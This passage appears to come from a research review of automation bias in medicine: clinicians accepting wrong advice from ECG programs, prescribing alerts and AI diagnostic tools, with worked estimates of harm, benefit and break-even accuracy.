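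Publication bias could push the figure in the same direction. Researchers who found that wrong advice made no difference may not have reported it, especially if over-reliance was not their main subject. The usual check is a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. A gap among the small studies suggests that some are missing. Goddard included a funnel plot but acknowledged that four points were too few to interpret.

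She later converted the pooled result into a standardised effect size of 0.6, conventionally a "medium" effect, to plan her own experiment. This number is less reliable than the ratio because she divided the difference between the groups by the spread of error rates among the four studies, when she should have used the spread among individual clinicians. From the effect size, she calculated that she needed 72 participants, but she ended up with 26.

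Still, all four studies found effects in the same direction, and the simplest explanation is that wrong computer output causes some additional errors. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the largest study, Tsai's, the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.48, which is consistent with no effect. A cautious interpretation is that doctors who saw wrong readings of difficult electrocardiograms made perhaps one extra error in every eight or nine decisions.

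### Lyell and Coiera on the difficulty of checking

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, generally believed that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once. Skitka's students fit this view because they had to control a joystick while watching their gauges, but doctors also showed the bias when reading one electrocardiogram at a time.

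Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared the human factors studies with the health care studies to see whether the tasks explained the difference. They found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and had high verification complexity, meaning it took a lot of mental work to check whether the tool's output was right.

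If a tool warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the list of allergies is on the same screen, the prescriber can check the warning in a few seconds. But if a machine prints "atrial fibrillation" above an electrocardiogram, the doctor has to look for the small wave that normally precedes each heartbeat, measure whether the beats are irregular, and consider whether a tremor could have produced the same pattern. These checks are most of the work of reading the electrocardiogram, so the doctor saves time only by skipping some of them, which makes it possible to accept a wrong diagnosis.

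Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision demands, rather than with multitasking itself. The work of checking also seems to add up across simultaneous tasks. Cognitive load could therefore explain the bias in both settings, since a student watching several simple gauges while steering may be as overloaded as a doctor reading one difficult tracing. If so, a hospital can't assume that clinicians are safe from automation bias just because they are dealing with one patient without interruption.

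The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since it comes from comparing studies, such as those of pilots and doctors, that also differed in their participants, their tools and the reliability of those tools. Researchers also had no agreed measure of complexity. Some defined it by the mental demands of a task, and others looked at difficulty, meaning the share of people who got the task right.

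Lyell and Coiera also criticized researchers for reporting automation bias in very different ways and noted that few had tested whether the errors significantly exceeded those in a control group. Control groups are especially important for testing a theory about difficult tasks, because people make more mistakes on difficult tasks with or without a tool. In Goddard's four studies, a researcher without a control group would have seen clinicians make errors 54% of the time and might have attributed all of those errors to the computer.

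Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the cognitive-load explanation in a prescribing experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They found both omission and commission errors when the decision support was wrong, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made a detectable difference. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, though the experiment may not have raised the load enough. In a 2019 paper, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi reported that people checked prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. The evidence that people check less with a tool is therefore stronger than the evidence that a heavy mental load is the reason.

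### Reviews of AI advice

Nearly all of Goddard's evidence predates modern machine learning. Romeo and Conti (2025) sought to update it in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, which covers studies published between January 2015 and April 2025. The review included 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Health care was the most common field, with 11 studies. Other fields included national security, finance, public administration and recruitment.

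Romeo and Conti searched much more narrowly than Goddard. In PubMed they required "automation bias" or "over-reliance" in the title or abstract, which returned only 31 records, and they kept three. Such a search easily misses studies that use other terms. They added papers from reference lists and their own files, but excluded conference papers and preprints, which computing researchers often publish.

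The review shows that researchers had begun to study over-reliance deliberately. They planted wrong recommendations in many of the experiments, so they could report over-reliance as a main result. The most common measure was agreement with incorrect AI advice. As in the older research, this measure includes errors that people would have made anyway, unless the study also records what they would have decided alone.

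Romeo and Conti did not pool the results, and the experiments probably differed too much for an average to be useful. They also treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, saying they were following earlier reviews, but Goddard had examined the two separately in her thesis.

Some of the experiments found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to decide whether to end teachers' contracts, with advice from an algorithm. Participants followed the advice selectively, and were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two other research groups also concluded that people mainly accept advice that agrees with what they already think. This makes counts of agreement with wrong advice harder to interpret, since the advice may have confirmed an error the person had already made.

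Other experiments found drops in accuracy that look far larger than Goddard's 12 percentage points. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions that the AI system was simulated and the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

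The drop of 60 percentage points and Goddard's 12 measure different things. Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so their figure combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. For example, if an inexperienced reader working alone would have classified half of the mammograms correctly, about 30 points would be harm and 30 would be help. The researchers had also just shown the radiologists ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility.

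In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues combined a review with a bowtie analysis, a safety engineering method that sets out the possible causes of an unwanted event on one side, its consequences on the other, and the measures that might interrupt the sequence in between. The diagram does not give an error rate, but a hospital could use it to decide where it needs safeguards.

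*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative AI's fluent, confident prose could make clinicians trust its advice more than they should. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

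## Experiments that compared clinicians with and without wrong advice

Goddard's pooled estimate came from experiments that measured how much more often clinicians erred on the same cases when they saw a wrong output from a tool than when they saw none. In these experiments, experts first settle the right answer to each case. The researchers then run the tool and pick out the cases it gets wrong, or write wrong outputs themselves. Finally, they show the output to some clinicians, chosen at random, and not to others. If the clinicians who saw a wrong output make more errors than the others, by more than chance would explain, the output caused the extra errors.

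In some experiments, each clinician either always sees the tool's output or never does. In crossover experiments, every clinician works on some cases with the output and some without it, so differences in skill between clinicians cannot distort the comparison.

This design measures the harm done by each wrong output. It does not measure how often wrong outputs reach clinicians, because the researchers decide how many to include, usually far more than a hospital would tolerate. Participants who see several wrong outputs in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be at work. But they may also check less carefully because no real patient is at risk, and it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

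### The four early experiments

In 1995 Hillson and colleagues asked 40 family physicians and general internists to diagnose ten written cases, each with an electrocardiogram, some of which came with a computer reading. Correct readings helped the doctors. Wrong readings raised their error rate from 70% to 87%, a difference of 17 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 32). The interval is probably too narrow, because each doctor made only about three of these decisions.

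Tsai and colleagues (2003) ran a crossover experiment in which 30 internal medicine residents interpreted electrocardiograms with and without a computer reading. Cardiologists had established what each tracing showed, and the cardiologists who scored the answers did not know whether a resident had seen the computer reading.

| | Without the reading | With the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
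| Correct answers where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong reading | 34.6% | 67.7% |

In the last two rows, seeing a wrong reading nearly doubled the share of residents' answers that agreed with it, an increase of 33 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy fell by only about eight points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

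Part of the explanation is that some residents who would have been wrong anyway replaced their own error with the computer's, which raises agreement but leaves accuracy unchanged. The two measures also cannot have the same denominator, because 67.7% agreement and 48.3% accuracy add up to more than 100%. A resident could probably repeat a false statement from the computer and still report the true finding on the same tracing. Agreement is the better measure of how strongly a reading influences doctors, while accuracy is closer to what matters for the patient. Quoting only the rise in agreement makes the harm look about four times as large.

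Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, examined treatment decisions as well as diagnoses. At teaching conferences, they presented one case to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine, who each took a handout from a concealed stack. The electrocardiogram had a computer reading of acute ischaemia on 56 handouts and no reading on the other 49. The computer reading was wrong, and according to *Article review* (2010), a medical blog summary, the patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and a normal cardiac catheterisation.

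Residents who saw the wrong computer reading were about three times as likely to recommend urgent revascularisation, the treatment to reopen a blocked artery, as those who did not (17 of 56 against 5 of 49). The difference was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 35. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how they read the tracing itself, and Southern and Arnsten concluded that researchers who look only at doctors' interpretations will underestimate the effect of a wrong computer reading.

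Their percentages imply that 28 of the 56 residents with the wrong reading, and 20 of the 49 without it, thought the tracing showed ischaemia. (Adding the revascularisation decisions gives 45 and 25, the numbers in Goddard's meta-analysis, so she did count each resident twice.) Among the residents who diagnosed ischaemia, 15 of 28 with the computer reading recommended revascularisation, compared with 5 of 20 without it. If the reading had affected only the diagnosis, about 7 of the 56 would have recommended the procedure, but 17 did. Most of the effect therefore came at the step from diagnosis to treatment, perhaps because residents felt confident enough to act when the computer agreed with them.

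The residents who diagnosed ischaemia after seeing the computer reading may have differed from those who diagnosed it unaided, so the comparison between them is no longer randomised. The experiment also did not rule out that the wrong reading changed a good many residents' diagnoses, because the gap between 50% and 41% has an interval of about −10 to +28 points. The findings rest on a single electrocardiogram, and no resident saw a correct reading, so the experiment did not measure the tool's benefit.

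Sowan and colleagues (2006) studied nurses who checked simulated drug infusions for children against either computer-generated or handwritten orders to find setup errors. The nurses missed more errors with the computer-generated orders, but the difference of 12.5 points has an interval of about −4 to +29, so taken alone it could be due to chance.

The orders were not necessarily wrong, so "complacency" would be a better term than "commission error" for any loss of care. People may assume that somebody has already checked a tidy printed order. The experiment has no separate results for right and wrong advice.

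### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

A tool that misleads clinicians in some cases may still be worth having. Suppose it is right in a share *a* of cases. When it is right, it adds *g* percentage points to the clinicians' accuracy, and when it is wrong, it removes *h*. The wrong cases make up the remaining share, 1 − *a*, so the net change in accuracy is:

*a*·*g* − (1 − *a*)·*h*

The tool breaks even when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *a*·*g* = *h* − *a*·*h*. Solving for *a* gives:

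*a* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

In Tsai's experiment, a correct reading raised accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%, so *g* is 15.0 points. A wrong reading added 15 errors to 180 decisions, so *h* is 8.3 points. The computer would break even if it read about 36% of findings correctly (8.3 / 23.3). If it read nine out of ten correctly, it would raise the residents' accuracy by 12.7 points, and if it read three out of ten correctly, it would lower their accuracy by 1.3 points. Since the loss from wrong readings might be between zero and about 19 points, the true break-even point could be anywhere from zero to a little over half.

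The break-even point is low because the residents used their own judgement. If they had copied every reading, their accuracy would have been 100% where the computer was right and zero where it was wrong. Then *g* would be 46.9 and *h* 56.7, and the computer would need to be right about 55% of the time to break even, roughly as often as the residents were on their own. Residents who sometimes reject a wrong reading can benefit from a computer that is less accurate than they are.

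In the experiment, the computer's readings helped on balance, raising the residents' accuracy over all findings from 48.9% to 55.4%. The 48.9% is lower than both unaided figures in the table, so the total must include findings outside both groups, probably ones missing from the computer's readings. The formula leaves out such findings, so the harm from a computer's omissions has to be measured separately.

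It also treats all errors as equally serious. If each error caused by wrong advice did ten times as much harm as a correct reading prevented, *h* would in effect be 83, and the break-even point would rise to 85%. This could happen if a tool mostly corrected minor findings but occasionally sent a healthy patient for an invasive procedure, as the wrong reading in Southern and Arnsten's case might have done.

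The values of *g* and *h* depend on who uses the tool and how reliable it is, so a break-even point measured with one version does not reliably predict the next version's.

### Missing and false alerts in electronic prescribing

None of the four early experiments measured both the effect of a tool failing to give a needed warning and the effect of a false alarm. Lyell and colleagues measured the two separately in a prescribing experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario had a short patient history and a list from which the student entered medicines.

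Every scenario contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and all the others were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. In three scenarios the system checked nothing, and the students knew this. In another three it warned about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it missed the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a safe one.

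An omission error meant prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error meant leaving out a safe medicine because of the false alert. For comparison, the researchers also counted how often students left out a safe medicine when the system raised no alert about it.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
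| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students could have caught the errors. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. The students could open a standard drug reference from the alert itself or from the ordering screen, and were told to believe the reference if it disagreed with the alert. Many who overrode a false alert gave the reference as their reason. Those who accepted a false alert had access to the same reference, which makes this a clearer case of automation bias than a wrong reading of an ambiguous electrocardiogram.

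Lyell and colleagues report 28.7% more omission errors and 56.9% more commission errors, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, omission errors rose by 58%, from 49.1% to 77.8%, and commission errors became almost nine times as common. They also report that wrong alerts increased prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. This overstates the increase, because they excluded more scenarios without alerts than scenarios with wrong alerts. Dividing the errors by the number of scenarios analysed (324 without alerts and 356 with wrong alerts) gives an increase of about 70%.

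Even so, the effects are well above the 12 points in Goddard's four studies. The students had little experience of prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. The system also made it easy to comply with a false alert, since students could remove the medicine at once but had to give a reason for keeping it. Students who removed a needed medicine may also have felt safe because they had prescribed nothing harmful.

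The break-even formula works for errors as well as for accuracy, with *g* as the errors that correct alerts prevent and *h* as those that wrong alerts add.

| Experiment and outcome | Gain when right (*g*) | Loss when wrong (*h*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai, accuracy | 15.0 | 8.3 | 36% |
| Lyell and colleagues, dangerous medicine prescribed | 40.8 | 28.7 | 41% |
| Lyell and colleagues, safe medicine left out | 2.1 | 56.9 | 96% |
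| Lyell and colleagues, both errors added together | 42.9 | 85.6 | 67% |

If only dangerous prescriptions count, the alerts would have done more good than harm even if they were correct in only two out of five scenarios. If both kinds of error count equally, the alerts would have to be correct in two out of three. Most prescribers would consider a potentially lethal prescription worse than a missing medicine, which would lower the required share.

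These shares do not apply to hospitals. Every scenario contained a dangerous prescription, so a correct system always had an error to prevent, whereas most real orders are safe and need no alert. The incorrect system also made two errors in each scenario, missing a needed alert and giving a false one. The students saw at most one alert at a time and had just been told that the system was highly accurate. Prescribers used to pointless warnings would probably follow fewer alerts, both correct and false.

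### Recent trials with an unaided comparison

Researchers now use the same design to test AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors took part in simulated consultations while software suggested diagnoses. The software also ran for doctors in the unaided group, with its suggestions hidden, so the researchers knew what it would have advised.

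The software was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations with visible suggestions and in 47 of the 120 with hidden ones. Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%). Those who did not see it made a matching error in 19 of the 47 (40%). The researchers interpreted each match in the first group as adoption of the suggestion, but doctors in the second group often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it. The suggestion can account for perhaps 16 or 17 of the 57 percentage points, and this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

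Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a worse balance of benefit and harm in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Taken at face value, these results put *g* close to zero and the break-even share close to 100%, so even a few wrong explanations would make the tool harmful on balance. However, a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit. Novices may also lack the knowledge to use a correct explanation, in which case the result would not apply to experienced doctors.

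In a study described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, laypeople who read a language model's explanations became about 13% more accurate when the model was right and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. If both changes start from the same baseline, the model would have to be right more than about 62% of the time to help them. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong, even with a convincing rationale. This conflicts with the other results for clinicians, probably because *h* depends on how well the reader knows the subject of the particular cases.

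The most detailed of the recent experiments concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In the preprint *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage shrank or disappeared in most of the researchers' categories of complex cases, where doctors would most want help.

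The researchers then gave written versions of such cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw AI advice on all cases but one, chosen at random. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of these unaided decisions. A physician who always followed the AI system's single recommended treatment would have chosen optimally in only 31.8% of decisions, yet the physicians who saw this recommendation did so in 56.3%.

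Physicians given poor advice did nine points better than unaided physicians. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), so the experiment does not show that poor advice helped them. But it does count against the view that doctors simply take on the error rate of the tool they are using, since they should then have done worse than unaided physicians.

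Physicians who saw the system's advice chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. This shift was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which Sivaraman and colleagues interpreted as a sign of possible unwarranted reliance. The physicians seem to have avoided worse decisions because many of them adjusted a poor recommendation instead of accepting it. The researchers had arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians, and these nearby treatments were far more often optimal than treatments further away.

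The adjustment was only a trend (p = 0.09) in a secondary analysis, and it depended on the kind of decision. Fluid doses lie on a scale, so a recommendation of slightly too much can lead a doctor towards the right amount. A doctor given a false label of "acute ischaemia" has no similar option that is nearly right. Wrong advice may therefore do less harm in dosing decisions than in diagnosis, although the experiments compared here differ in too many other ways to test this.

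Sivaraman and colleagues also tested two less direct forms of advice, hoping to make physicians think for themselves. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider made optimal choices in 47.9% of decisions, about the same as unaided physicians. Those who saw options to avoid made optimal choices in 42.9%, significantly fewer than those who saw a single recommendation. Wrong advice against a treatment can also mislead physicians. When the system wrongly listed a good treatment among those to avoid, physicians chose it in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians.

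### Recent trials that compared wrong advice with good advice

Other trials have no unaided group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked whether training protects doctors from automation bias. Their trial, first published as a preprint without peer review, included 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians had access to error-free advice. For the others, the researchers had inserted clinically important errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

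The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that the assessors would not know which group each physician was in. They scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, including the alternatives considered and the next steps proposed, as well as the final diagnosis. The average score was about 85% with error-free advice and 73% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 21.

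Each piece of flawed advice probably had a larger effect than that. Three of the six cases had correct advice in both groups, so if the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference arose in the other three, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, the difference among them would be around 40 points. This estimate is rough because the physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have differed from those who did not.

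Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, Qazi's trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so all these figures combine the harm from flawed advice with any help from good advice. The quality of the advice still mattered after 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether the training reduced over-reliance, because every participant had received it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a later trial by the same group of a possible remedy.

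*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a column by the physician Brian Hudes, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint, also not peer-reviewed. Researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other severe neurological conditions. For some of the decisions, they deliberately steered the AI advice towards a harmful choice. The physicians made a harmful decision in 49.4% of these, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

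This comparison is also with good advice rather than no advice, so the bad advice may not account for the whole 47-point difference. The low rate with good advice suggests that the physicians could recognise or accept the safe choice when somebody pointed to it, but not that they would have found it without help.

The experiment also tested sabotage rather than ordinary error. A program that misreads a tracing may produce an absurd diagnosis that any doctor would reject, while a person who writes harmful advice on purpose can choose something plausible. The result is therefore relevant to hospitals worried about tampering, but it probably exaggerates the harm from accidental errors. It would help to do what Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) proposes, and test how people respond to good, mediocre and poor performance from the same technology,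 instead of only the extremes.

According to Hudes, only two of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice. Yet about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so many physicians must have rejected a harmful recommendation while assuming it was an ordinary error. Doctors need to know the right treatment for the patient to reject bad advice, but to recognise an attack they have to notice a pattern across several recommendations. The physicians had little chance to do that with only a handful of written cases each.

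## Experiments that recorded answers before and after advice

Researchers can come closer to identifying which clinicians were misled by wrong advice if they ask each one to record a decision before seeing the tool's advice and again afterwards. A control group shows only how many extra errors the wrong advice causes.

In a negative consultation, a clinician answers correctly before using the tool and incorrectly afterward. In a positive consultation, the answer goes from wrong to right. Goddard considered negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias because they leave out people who were already wrong. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends ibuprofen in 100 cases, and doctors prescribe it in 50. If they had already written "ibuprofen" in 35 of those 50 cases and the right drug in the other 15, the tool misled them in at most 15 cases. Counting every wrong decision that followed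 wrong advice would give 50.

A drawback of this design is that doctors must look at the case and write down an answer before they see the advice. When a diagnosis is already printed above an electrocardiogram, they may never look properly at the tracing. These experiments therefore mostly detect what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, where people defer to the machine despite having seen the contrary evidence. They may understate how often a tool misleads people when its advice comes first.

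### The four studies behind the range of 6–11%

Goddard's range for negative consultations draws on four studies, two of which tested general diagnostic programs such as QMR and Iliad. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman et al., 1999) compared two such systems at several sites. In 12% of cases, clinicians had the correct diagnosis after the consultation but not before, and in 6% they had it before but not after, for a net gain of 6 percentage points.

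In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) reported on 70 participants who completed 272 cases. The participants replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 21 of these (8%). As the title suggests, the researchers were mainly interested in how the program displayed its diagnoses.

The other two studies were about searching for information online. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) had 26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 clinical nurse consultants answer questions on eight clinical scenarios before and after using an online search system. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* appears to describe the same experiment. The participants,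 who had an average of 17 years of clinical experience, had to find documents that supported their answers and were told to spend no more than ten minutes on each question. One question was whether current evidence supports putting drainage tubes into the eardrums of a child with normal hearing (it does not). The share of right answers rose from 29% before searching to 50% after, but 7% of answers went from right to wrong.

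McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), in *Effectiveness of Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources*, visited primary care physicians in their offices. Each physician answered 23 multiple-choice questions, then picked two and looked for the answers in whatever electronic sources they preferred. According to Preddie (2008), in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*, these included collections of systematic reviews, the medical literature database Medline, and Google. Twenty-three physicians searched for 46 answers. They had 18 right before searching and 19 right afterwards, because six answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

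The upper end of the range, 11%, is therefore five answers out of 46. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. Goddard relied on the study too heavily when she planned her own experiment, because she thought it had 26 participants with 46 cases each, or nearly 1,200 cases in total. Most of the physicians came from a scheme in which clinicians rate newly published research, and Preddie doubted that they could represent primary care in general.

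A search system does not recommend a particular answer. The clinician chooses the search terms, decides which documents to open and works out what they imply for the patient. Any of these steps can go wrong even if every document is accurate. McKibbon and Fridsma named automation bias as one possible reason for the lost answers, alongside poor choice of sources, ineffective searching and lack of time. Without the two search studies, the range narrows to 6–8% and rests on two experiments with diagnostic programs that doctors had to consult deliberately.

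### Percentages of what?

All four rates are calculated from all cases, including those the clinician got wrong at the start, although only a right answer can become wrong. Out of every 100 answers in the study by Westbrook and colleagues, 29 were right before the search and seven of those became wrong, so the clinicians gave up about 24% of their right answers. In the study by McKibbon and Fridsma, clinicians gave up five out of 18, or 28%.

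The same adjustment applies to the benefits. In the Westbrook study, seven answers per 100 went from right to wrong and the net gain was 21, so about 28 must have gone from wrong to right. Since 71 had been wrong at the start, clinicians corrected about 39% of their wrong answers after searching. They were thus more likely to correct a wrong answer (39%) than to abandon a right one (24%), but these rates are much closer together than the unadjusted 28% and 7%.

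Both denominators are valid. A hospital manager who wants to know how often a tool will turn right answers into wrong ones needs the share of all cases. A researcher studying how well clinicians keep a correct judgement needs the share of initially right answers, because the share of all cases can make poor performers look resistant to bad advice. If a group gets only 10% of cases right before advice, its negative consultation rate can't exceed 10% of all cases, even if every right answer becomes wrong after advice.

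Some of the right answers may also have been guesses, especially when fewer than a third of answers were right to begin with. People probably give up a guess more easily than a firm conclusion. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, examined how doctors changed their diagnoses of skin lesions after seeing a program's opinion. Goddard reports that the doctors in this study who were less confident in their own diagnosis were more likely to accept the program's. If a lost right answer was a guess, it is weaker evidence that the tool overrode the doctor's knowledge, though the loss matters just as much to the patient.

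### Answers that change on a second look

A clinician who sees the same question twice may change their answer without any new information, because they remember something, lose confidence, or guess differently. None of the four studies had a control group that answered twice without help, so the tool may not have caused some of their negative consultations. Goddard left the four studies out of her meta-analysis for this reason.

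In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) later showed how large the problem can be. They asked 111 primary care physicians 14 yes/no questions about treatments and risks. A computer then drew four questions for each physician to look up in PubMed, a free search engine for medical research. The physician had got two of these right and two wrong, but the researchers did not say which. Two physicians had made no mistakes and looked up only two questions each. Finally, the physicians answered all 14 questions again.

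| | Looked up | Not looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 222 | 746 |
| Of these, wrong the second time | 41 (18%) | 44 (6%) |
| Wrong at first | 218 | 368 |
| Of these, right the second time | 84 (39%) | 35 (10%) |

These counts come from adding up the rows of the published tables. Physicians abandoned 6% of their right answers when they did not search. A random draw decided which right answers they looked up, so 6% is a fair estimate of the share of those they would have abandoned without searching. About a third of the right answers abandoned after a search would therefore have been abandoned anyway. The researchers' own percentages, which use all answers as the denominator, are 4.0% without a search and about 9% with one. Calculating the share from these percentages gives over 40%, which is misleading because physicians had initially answered half of the searched questions correctly,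 compared with about two-thirds of the others.

Physicians also corrected 10% of their wrong answers on a second look, so the adjustment applies to changes in both directions. After subtracting these changes, searching still led them to change about 13 in every 100 right answers to wrong ones and to correct about 29 in every 100 wrong answers.

Subtracting a third from every other negative consultation rate would be a mistake, because the chance of an arbitrary change depends on the kind of answer required. A physician who has no idea will change a yes/no answer half the time, but one who has typed out the name and dose of a drug is much less likely to write a different prescription for no reason. McKibbon and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of Medline searches, by Hersh and his group, in which 4.5% and 10.5% of answers went from right to wrong. The 4.5% rate is below the 6–11% range,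 which describes only the four studies Goddard found, so a tool's rate can fall outside it.

### Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

Goddard designed her own experiment specifically to measure negative consultations. She built a simulated prescribing tool and controlled its reliability. She had considered recording prescriptions in real surgeries, but nobody knew how often the existing systems gave wrong advice, so she could not work out how many doctors she would need to watch. She published the experiment's results with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2014.

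Each general practitioner saw 20 short written cases, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard, and could assume that the stated diagnosis was correct. The doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. The simulator then showed its advice and gave the doctor the option to change the prescription. The advice was wrong in six cases chosen at random for each doctor, three at each level of difficulty.

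The wrong advice was plausible. In one case, a 23-year-old man had an infected bursa, the fluid-filled cushion at the point of the elbow. He needed the antibiotic flucloxacillin and a painkiller. The incorrect options were painkillers alone, such as ibuprofen, which might have made him feel better while the infection continued. When six people tested the simulator beforehand, those who noticed something odd were mostly unsure about the wrong advice and did not reject it outright. One tester, who evidently knew what the study was about, described switching to the wrong antidepressant as "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

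The 26 doctors made 520 decisions and changed their prescription in 117 of them. Of these changes, 68 (13.1% of all decisions) replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and 27 (5.2%) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the other 22, the doctors presumably exchanged one acceptable prescription for another, or one mistake for another.

The tool gave wrong advice in 156 decisions. If all 27 negative consultations were among these, doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 17% of them. The share of right answers lost must be higher, because some doctors were already wrong before they saw the advice. For example, if doctors were initially right in half of the 156 decisions, they gave up about a third of their right answers.

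Goddard made the tool right 70% of the time because an aviation study had suggested that people are more watchful, and perform better, when a system is less reliable than that. If a real system gave wrong advice in 5% of cases, and doctors switched as readily as they did in this experiment, fewer than 1% of prescriptions would change from right to wrong. But doctors would have more reason to trust such a system, so they would probably switch more often.

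Her scoring rules made changes in both directions look somewhat more common. Doctors often named a suitable drug without giving a dose. If they later added the right dose from the advice, she marked the first answer wrong, and if they added a wrong one, she marked the first answer right. The same incomplete prescription could therefore count as right or wrong, depending on what the doctor did next. She explained that she was more interested in the direction of change than in whether each answer met an absolute standard. That is reasonable, but in some of the 27 negative consultations the doctor may only have added a missing dose. Three experts who checked a sample of 20 cases agreed with the scoring 85% of the time.

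Recruitment was a more serious problem. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 general practitioners, of whom 119 opened the email and 23 clicked through to the study. Including contacts of the university, 34 doctors registered and 26 finished. They had between two and 40 years of clinical experience. Doctors who volunteer for an online experiment about prescribing software may be more interested in such software than their colleagues. The ethics committee had also required a warning on the study's information page that some of the answers might be incorrect. The warning probably made the doctors more careful, so it is hard to know whether the 5.2% is too high or too low for doctors at work. Its advantage over the older rates is that the reader knows how often the advice was wrong.

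### Pathologists with AI advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied the same measure to an AI system that reads microscope images. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye and often disagree.

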